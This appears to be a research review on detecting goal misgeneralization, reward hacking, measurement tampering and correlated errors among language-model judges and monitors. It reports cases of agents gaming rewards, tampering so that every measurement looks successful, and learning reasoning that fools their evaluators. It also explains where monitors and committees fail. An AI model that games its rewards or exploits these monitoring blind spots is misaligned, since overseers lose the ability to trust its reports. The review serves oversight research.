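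Other tasks need more levels in which the right and wrong goals differ. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal when these levels are too rare. If the score on each level is between 0 and 1, and the goals differ in 1% of levels, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may therefore never correct the goal. In two of their three maze tasks, agents kept the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. Bootstrapping would not help much, because each ensemble member's sample would contain roughly the same small share of these levels.

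Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with training that selects levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In a task where a mouse had to find cheese, usually in one corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. The method requires a correct reward in those levels and a good estimate of the best achievable reward. With a poor estimate, one version did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests.

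### Asking for help when uncertain

An uncertain agent could ask for help instead of setting off an alarm. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the right end of each level and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

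Trinh and colleagues tried five signals from the agent's action probabilities, such as a low probability for the most likely action or a high entropy across all actions. With each signal, the agent did better than it did without help, and by about the same amount. But it asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. They suggest that uncertainty rose at the wall because the level did not end there as usual.

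Trinh and colleagues set a threshold to flag a given percentage of steps in training. With the coin moved, the agent made requests on almost exactly the same percentage of steps. Its uncertainty occurred at different times but hardly increased overall, so it would have been nearly useless for detecting that the levels had changed.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a compact region around normal data and measures how far new data lie outside it. It was barely better than the action signals when applied to the game's images, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, but its requests for help did not coincide with the coin's appearance. Requesting help at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action signals, probably because random requests also came early in the level,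 when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when the expert should take over. The helper that received the game's images called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The helper that received only the agent's internal features called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It tended to call near ledges, where many coins were. They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the features might represent the coin in a form that the helper failed to use. If the conclusion is right, though, value heads that share those features could not disagree about the coin.

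A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot arms, and found that no signal was reliably best. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on the agent's action outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. In 15 environments, helpers trained on the test conditions did better when their inputs included the raw observations than when they used only the agent's internal features or outputs.

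These results are less informative about wrong goals than Trinh and colleagues' results. Danesh and colleagues changed the difficulty of the CoinRun levels, not the position of the coin, so they mainly tested whether agents could detect the limits of their skill. They also scored each method by its total reward minus a penalty for every step under the expert's control. Useful help raises this score, but the score does not show whether the help came before or after a mistake.

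### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

A monitor can also measure disagreement between an agent and a trusted one that people have already checked, which need not share the agent's errors. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this idea on agents that controlled traffic or set restrictions in a simulated pandemic. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Large models learned to block cars on a slip road from merging, which kept the main road fast but left those cars stranded. Smaller models let cars merge with only a slight slowdown, so a small or medium-sized model served as the trusted agent.

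The detectors measured how far apart the two policies' action probabilities were at each step. One of their measures was the *Hellinger distance*:

H = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action i. If the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9, the distance is √(1 − 0.894), or about 0.32. Identical policies have a distance of 0.

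Pan and colleagues combined the steps by taking either the mean distance or the range, from smallest to largest. If two policies differ by 0.32 on one step in a hundred and are otherwise identical, the mean is 0.003 but the range is 0.32. They labelled each policy acceptable or problematic from its true reward, and the detectors had the following AUROCs:

| Task and fault in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
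|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, too narrow a scope | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Second traffic task, wrong weights | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

*Jensen–Shannon* is another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one task, and the best detector for the pandemic was the worst for three of the four traffic tasks. An engineer who did not know the fault in advance would not have known which detector to choose.

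A policy can also differ from a trusted one without misbehaving. The trusted policies in Pan and colleagues' tests earned an acceptable reward but not the highest possible one, so a better policy would differ from them too. Comparing policies can reveal a wrong goal only in situations where the policies' goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun, a trusted agent whose goal was to reach the coin would behave almost exactly like one whose goal was to go right, until someone moved the coin.

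Small differences in action can also have large consequences. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated diabetes treatment in which a policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. The two policies' action probabilities were close, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The paper recommends comparing the states that the policies reach as well as their actions.

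The experiments tested this as a training penalty, not as a detector. On the glucose task, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600, where higher is better. The best penalty on differences in actions gave −73,400, and the best penalty on differences in states and actions gave −47,600. Unlike a training penalty, a detector based on states could find a difference only after the patient's glucose had changed, unless engineers ran the policy in a simulator first.

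### Newer comparisons of language models

More recent work compares a language model with the version from before its last stage of training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the comparison to reconstruct the goal that training instilled. Rearranging the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives

reward = β · log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for each prompt

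The method trains a network to pick out the new model's answer when it is mixed with four answers from the old model, and treats the network's score as the reconstructed reward. A second network splits this score into features, such as needless caveats or repetition. The method then flags features that add unusually much to the score on known examples of reward hacking.

The detector's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.91 on three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward score and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as checking length. The improvement depends on having about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against hacks nobody has anticipated.

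Comparisons without such examples miss more. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the words whose scores changed most between the two models, and found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a model that had been trained to assume its user was female. Both methods missed this and instead reported shorter, less detailed answers, which were a real side effect of the training.

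A monitor can also judge an agent's record without a trusted model for comparison. In *RH-Detect*, the three language models that best recognised reward hacking each had an AUROC of 0.96, while the weakest had 0.817. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* follows Pan and colleagues in framing the task as anomaly detection. In this 2026 benchmark, language models judge several coding attempts together, including benign ones.

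Much of the evidence may be in the agent's written reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network on labelled records of agents working at a command line. With the agents' reasoning included, the network caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%, and it mostly missed hacks that consisted of ordinary commands for listing and reading files. The difference may be partly artificial, because a language model had rewritten the reasoning in the hacked records to remove mentions of hacking, and the network could have learned to recognise that model's style. Larger language models caught 44% from actions alone at the same false-positive rate, in an earlier test on a somewhat different set of records.

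### Altered measurements

In *measurement tampering*, a system alters several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it has not. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with short programs that simulate a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed list of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

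In one program, a robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. Other lines of code make the shine check always return the right number and the printed list always include a diamond. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. Any number of reward models that relied on these measurements would agree that the diamond was safe. Giving each model a different measurement can expose a single faulty sensor, but it would not help here because all three measurements are wrong.

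Sensors can freeze together by accident, but tampering is more likely to make measurements agree, because incomplete tampering leaves a contradiction that a monitor can notice. If a system earns reward only when every measurement is positive, training favours tampering that alters all of them.

A disagreement alarm would miss some of the tampering in the vault data. In the part of the training data where tampering was possible, the measurements contradicted one another in 15% of programs. They were all positive in another 50%, but the diamond was missing in a fifth of those. Roger and colleagues chose these proportions, which therefore do not indicate how common tampering would be in practice.

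One of their detection methods uses cases where the measurements contradict each other to detect tampering in cases where they all agree. It first trains a language model to predict the measurements from the program. It then trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish programs with contradictory measurements from simple programs where tampering is impossible. If successful and failed tampering produce similar internal activity, the classifier should also recognise tampering when all the measurements agree.

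This worked better than simple baselines on the vault programs, on stories about an AI system with a profit target, and on an artificial text-editing task. On the stories it was the best method but still far from perfect. It did not help on the most realistic task, judging whether a program was correct from its code and test results. In that task, an incorrect program can pass every test without altering anything. For example, if a function should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, it still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

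## Committees of language models: what they catch and when they are wrong together

A second language model that read the faulty adding function would probably notice that it doubles a number instead. Catching such errors is the appeal of a *committee*, an ensemble of separately built language models that judge answers or monitor another system. The critics in an ensemble often differ only in their random starting weights, whereas models from different companies also differ in design, training text and fine-tuning, so one might expect their errors to overlap much less.

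### Catching confident errors

A language model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten shows no uncertainty, so its own outputs give no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure instead how improbable a second model, the verifier, finds the answer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and its probabilities for the answer's T tokens give the *cross-model perplexity*:

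CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵥ(token t))

Here pᵥ is the verifier's probability for each token, given the question and the tokens before it. If an answer has two tokens and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. If it gives both 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The check takes little compute because the verifier does not have to write its own answer. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, and the verifier gave that token a low probability.

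Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models. The answering model's own entropy reached 0.595 and beat cross-model perplexity in only three pairs. The advantage came from errors that the verifier did not share. When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B, the average perplexity was nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both were wrong.

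The results were worse on a version of TriviaQA in which each question comes with a passage to read. There the model's own entropy did better in nine of 14 pairs, including all six pairs of similar size:

| Answering model | Verifier | AUROC, cross-model perplexity | AUROC, own entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.421 | 0.847 |
| OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.466 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3-8B | OLMo-7B | 0.587 | 0.859 |
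| Qwen-0.5B | Llama-1B | 0.520 | 0.778 |
| Qwen-0.5B | Qwen-7B | 0.816 | 0.778 |

In the first two rows, the verifier tended to assign higher perplexity to right answers than to wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the verifier may lack the same knowledge that the answering model lacks. They also note that a correct answer can have high perplexity because of its wording.

The verifier was at least as accurate as the answering model in every pair tested, so some of the success may come from a better model correcting a weaker one. This is clearest with a simpler check, in which both models answer and the operator sees whether the answers match. On the school-level maths problems of GSM8K, that check averaged an AUROC of 0.898, against 0.623 for perplexity. But one of the verifiers solved 90% of the problems on its own, so comparing answers with it was almost like using an answer key. An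 operator monitoring the strongest model available has no stronger verifier to use. The MMLU results are more encouraging, because the verifier's lead in accuracy there had almost no relation to how well perplexity worked.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meanings of several models' answers. Each model answers a question more than once, and a program scores the similarity of pairs of answers from 0 to 1. They then calculate

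own variability = 1 − average similarity among one model's answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the committee's

and treat the difference as epistemic uncertainty. A model that always gives the same wrong date has an own variability of 0. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to the committee's, the total is 0.7, and all of it comes from disagreement between models.

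The experiments covered ten tasks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the models disagreed clearly more about the wrong answers than about the right ones. With the same number of sampled answers, total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than the model's own variability on every task, by up to 0.15. The benefit for an operator was smaller, since after discarding the most uncertain 10% of answers by either measure, the accuracy of the rest differed by at most two percentage points.

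The method works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, so disagreement between them is only weak evidence that either is wrong.

### How often models share a wrong answer

Both methods need models that make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do, using the published answers behind two public rankings. On HELM, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's ranking, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

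The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not the share of errors that escape a second model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates this probability from the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, including 30 that both miss. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 30, they agree on 18 wrong answers, and the first model's other 82 errors produce a disagreement. A committee could therefore often give the same answer when both models are wrong and still expose most errors.

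More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, it predicts 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two points. Common origin mattered more on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where the same company added about seven points and the same base architecture about eight, compared with five for higher accuracy.

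Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right will agree on about 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.067/0.187, or about 0.36. Goel and colleagues calculate similarity from the probabilities the models give every option, not only their final choices. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar to each other.

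Shared mistakes affect how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself.

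### Panels of judges as alarms

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested a larger committee of nine models from seven companies. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges.

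All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. In 29 of the 51 joint failures, the judges all chose the same wrong label. In the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, and an operator would have noticed the disagreement.

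Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% from Kim and colleagues, which is an average over pairs of models. For example, if three models fail and split two to one, two thirds of them choose the more popular wrong option, but only one of the three pairs agrees.

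The counts in both studies show how such committees would have worked as disagreement alarms. Suppose the majority decides the answer and the alarm goes off whenever any member dissents:

| | Nine judges, sentence pairs | Fifteen models, Colombian law |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority verdicts | 280 | 48 |
| Share that set off the alarm | 90% | at least 90% |
| Right majority verdicts | 720 | 257 |
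| Share that set off the alarm | 60% | 63% |
| Unanimous verdicts that were right | 90.9% | at least 95% |

The law figures are lower limits because the models may have given different wrong answers to some of the five questions they all missed. The two alarms perform almost identically. Each catches about nine errors in ten, which is better than "two effective votes" suggests, but also goes off for about three fifths of the right answers. An operator could require two or three dissenters before acting, which would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

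The committees were less useful for getting the right answer. Kohli's panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%, and in the law study by 90.5% to 84.3%. Finding the best member requires known answers, so the comparison is a little unfair to the committees. Chen found that diversity helped among models of similar quality. On one hard benchmark, three different models voting together beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

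### When every model fails

An operator who knows only how often pairs of models fail together might try to calculate how often all the models on the committee fail together. The usual tool is a *Gaussian copula*. It gives each model a hidden, normally distributed score on each question, and the model fails when its score is too low. The operator sets the correlations between the scores so that each pair fails together as often as it does in the data.

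If the correlations are below 1, this calculation predicts that a large enough committee will almost always include a model that gets the question right. It therefore does not account for shared failures like those in Chen's earlier example, where every model gets the same few questions wrong even though the pairwise correlation is low.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 companies on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The copula predicted 2.1% with one common correlation and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The prediction matches the data by construction for two models, but as Chen enlarged the committee, the ratio of the actual rate to the single-correlation prediction rose to about 2.5, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. An earlier version of the analysis gave a ratio of 32 because it used the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes instead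 of the correlation between hidden scores. Chen corrected it and warns that other work on language models often makes the same mistake.

When all 67 models miss a question, they can still give many different wrong answers, and any disagreement alarm will then go off. A vote, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, must get the full 5.2% of questions wrong, but the models are unanimous in error on at most 5.2%, so an alarm may miss fewer.

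Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, both with and without answer options. With options, no question was missed by every model. Without them, ten were (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing explains part of the difference. If 50 models guess independently among four options, all of them miss about once in two million questions. Options also make models more likely to agree on a wrong answer, since there are only three to choose from. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often all the models in a committee are wrong and overstate how often they then give the same wrong answer.

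Five language models graded the free-text answers. They mostly agreed with one another, but that cannot rule out errors common to all five.

### Bad questions, hard questions and small samples

Some errors that models seem to share may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions, and two models both give the true answer to those. On the remaining questions, they err independently and choose at random among three wrong options. If each model has an error rate of 40% on the remaining questions, the two will give the same answer on 44% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each has an error rate of 10%, the figure is 84%. A few mistakes in the key could make accurate models appear to share more of their errors than weak ones do, which is the pattern Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report.

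Some questions are faulty or unfair. Of the five law questions that all 15 models missed, one depended on a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none". Another very hard question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

But wrong answer keys do not seem to be the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates, a task closer to value estimation than an exam is. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones. An audit marked 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

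Models may also be wrong together because some questions are hard or ambiguous. Kohli simulated judges that kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, with separate error rates for sentence pairs that people found easy, medium and hard. The simulated panel was right 94% of the time, whereas the real one was right 72%. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% of that gap, or 14% with ten levels of difficulty. On the 179 pairs that at least 80% of people labeled the same way, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

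These checks are not conclusive, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. The correction would not account for any sentence pair that is easy for people but hard for every language model. The distinction matters little to an operator, because if all the judges fail on a case that is hard for language models, their agreement is just as misleading.

Small samples are a bigger problem for some of the most direct comparisons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. To estimate chance agreement, Ding shuffled the wrong answers among questions, which preserves each model's preference for particular answer letters.

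| Claude model | Questions both it and GPT-4.1 missed | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

Agreement was significantly above chance for Haiku and Sonnet. For Opus, six matches out of 12 give a 95% interval from about 21% to 79%, which includes the chance level. The comparison therefore can't show whether Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, shared fewer errors with GPT-4.1 than Haiku and Sonnet did. On one of the six questions that all four models missed, every model chose D and the answer key listed B, so the key may be wrong.

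The order of the options adds noise too. In a separate test, the GPT-4.1 models chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which could indicate missing knowledge. The largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mostly from one small model. Once Ali removed that model and the effect of lucky guesses, little of the pattern remained. The high correlations in other studies include general difficulty, so this result does not contradict them, but it does suggest caution in attributing them to particular gaps in knowledge.

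### Why models err together

Choosing models from different companies provides much less independence than one might expect. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common online can reach all of them. Some results fit this explanation. In the HELM data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each company lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93.

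Manrique and colleagues similarly found that models clustered by ability more than by company. That result is weaker evidence because they grouped models by how often their answers matched. Two models that are each right almost 90% of the time will often give the same answers even if their errors are unrelated.

None of this shows that training data is the cause. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

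Models may also learn the same shortcuts. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, about half of the mistaken labels were "contradiction", although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the labels hardly affected the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased it, and the effective number fell to 1.94. Accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 69.2%. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between ability and similarity in models that had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Common instruction-tuning methods may therefore add to what the models already share.

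A third cause of shared errors is that some questions have attractive wrong options. Manrique and colleagues observed that models preferred a concrete, plausible option when the right answer was "none of the above" or "both". Such questions may explain why better models share more of their errors. As a model improves, it stops making scattered mistakes on ordinary questions, so the misleading ones account for a growing share of its remaining errors.

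### From exam questions to agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from exam questions, classification and comparisons between two answers. Measurements of committees that monitor agents over long tasks seem scarce. Kohli warns that correlations may differ for open-ended writing or code review.

Committees might do better at monitoring, because checking work is often easier than producing it, and a monitor may need to recognise only one harmful command in a long record. If members notice different kinds of harm, an operator who investigates every objection benefits from what each one notices. A majority vote would miss any problem that only one member noticed.

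Other differences make monitoring harder. The members usually read the same record of the agent's actions, so if it leaves out a step, they all lack the same information, as with five critics that depend on one stuck sensor. A task can also have many acceptable solutions, so judges may disagree about style or efficiency when nothing is wrong, as with the summaries that Hamidieh and colleagues tested. Harmful actions are also probably much rarer than wrong exam answers. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a panel with the same detection and false-alarm rates as Kohli's would raise only about one genuine alarm in every 670.

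Another concern is that judges favour models that resemble them. A company that monitors its agent with another version of the same model may be choosing the judge most likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. Using a different company's model probably helps, though the correlations in Kohli's panel suggest that it helps only a little.

### What agreement is worth

The value of a unanimous verdict depends on how much more often a committee is unanimous when it is right than when it is wrong:

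odds of being right afterwards = odds before × P(unanimous if right) / P(unanimous if wrong)

Kohli's panel was unanimous on 40% of the pairs that its majority got right and 10% of those it got wrong. Unanimity therefore multiplied the odds that the majority was right by about 3.9, from 2.6:1 to 10:1. For the Colombian law questions, the factor was at least 3.5. Kohli calculates that if the nine judges had voted independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, for odds of roughly 5,000:1.

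The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. Suppose one more judge had that accuracy, made errors unrelated to the panel's, and split them evenly between the two wrong labels. It would agree with a right verdict 67.5% of the time and with a wrong one about 16% of the time, so its agreement would multiply the odds that the verdict was right by about 4.2. That is slightly more than the factor of 3.9 from learning that all nine judges agreed.

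Dissent was even weaker evidence. When at least one judge disagreed, the odds that the majority was right fell only from 2.6 to 1.7, which means the majority was right 63% of the time.

These factors apply only to the tasks the researchers measured them on, and they can fall when a system trains against its judges. In an experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, a model learned formulaic reasoning that most of its four evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. If training makes wrong answers as likely as right ones to win unanimous approval, the factor falls to 1, and unanimous approval is no longer evidence that an answer is right.

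## Methods for exposing errors that all models share

An engineer cannot detect an error that all the models share from their scores alone. The engineer also needs a logical rule that correct answers must obey, new models that learn different patterns from the training data, an assumption about how errors behave, or outside evidence about the right answer.

### Contradictions in a value estimate

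Chess engines estimate the value of a position, and the rules of chess imply that some different-looking positions have the same value. For example, if neither side has pawns or can castle, rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the position's value. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such equivalences to test Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine whose evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and compared Leela's evaluations across rotations and reflections of each board. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%.

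Equivalent positions have the same correct value, so a model that evaluates them differently must be wrong about at least one, even if the correct value is unknown. If an engine evaluates two equivalent positions at 0.6 and 0, at least one evaluation is off by 0.3 or more. Likewise, if five critics in an ensemble all evaluate one position at 0.6 and the other at 0, they agree on both positions but share an error of at least 0.3 on one of them.

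Such failures are rare, but a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters positions to widen the gap found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much computation per position reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Value functions also have a consistency rule of their own, since the value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *Bellman error* measures how far a critic's estimates break this rule. If the critic's error is Δ now and Δ′ at the next step, then on average

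Bellman error = Δ − γΔ′

A nonzero Bellman error proves that some value estimate is wrong, but *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that a small one does not guarantee accurate values. With γ = 0.99, a critic that overrates every state by 10 has a Bellman error of only 0.1. A critic whose error alternates between +1 and −1 from one state to the next has a Bellman error of magnitude 1.99, although its estimates are ten times as accurate.

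### Contradictions that two models share

Gorbett and colleagues applied this idea to pairs of language models by giving each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. If two models both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, which proves that they share an error without needing labels to show which claim is false.

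The models could instead both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", which Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*. Neither model then contradicts itself, so their verdicts look the same as agreement on the correct answer.

The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims, and it is a lower bound on their false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those they also both accept the true claim, and in the other four they both accept only the false one. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. If both models accept only the true claim in 70 other pairs, an engineer without labels can't tell those pairs from the four, and so knows only that false agreement is between 6% and 80%.

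The experiments covered 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets, four of which could supply opposites. Gorbett and colleagues took each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to recognise true claims.

For the models' own answers, the floor revealed between 71% and 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. These figures were high partly because the models answered "Yes" too readily, which produces contradictions. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that the models accepted claims as often as the probes did, the range fell to 30–78%. The range for the probes was 5–77%. The 5% came from questions about short passages, where 73% of the probes' false agreement consisted of shared flips. These probes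 had been trained on both claims in each pair, which made them more consistent. Training a model to avoid contradictions can therefore hide its errors from this check without correcting them.

Probes were still more accurate than the models' own answers. At matched acceptance rates, two models' answers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, while two *mass-mean* probes, which use the difference between average activity for true claims and for false ones, jointly accepted 9.1%. The improvement came from higher accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors. Disagreement exposed only 43% of the more accurate probe's errors with mass-mean probes and 39% with probes fitted by logistic regression.

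Pairing models from different families made the errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

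About half of the false agreement would have occurred even if the errors had been independent, so lower correlation could remove only part of it. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. On the passage questions, the least correlated pair had a false agreement of 12.8%, about twice the 6.3% of the best pair, because its probes were less accurate. An engineer who picks a second model should measure its accuracy and its shared errors on realistic cases, rather than rely on it coming from another company.

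### Looking for errors among the agreed answers

The consistency floor shows that some agreed answers are wrong but does not detect the shared flips. Gorbett and colleagues therefore used labelled examples and the internal activity of both models to train a detector to identify false claims among those that two probes had both accepted. With mass-mean probes, the detector's AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on and 0.64 on new datasets. With logistic probes, it was 0.73 and 0.66. On new datasets the detector sometimes did worse than chance, with an AUROC as low as 0.11 for one pair of models.

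The detector did not benefit from having two models, since a version that used the activity of only the better model was slightly more accurate. The best way to find the shared errors in this experiment was to use a stronger probe. An ordinary logistic probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the errors that the mass-mean probes shared.

A simpler score, which needs no examples of shared errors, ranks the claims on which the two probes agree by how close the less certain probe is to its decision threshold. Its AUROC was 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones, better than the detector achieved on new datasets. But its probes were trained on labelled claims from the same dataset, so the comparison is biased in the score's favor.

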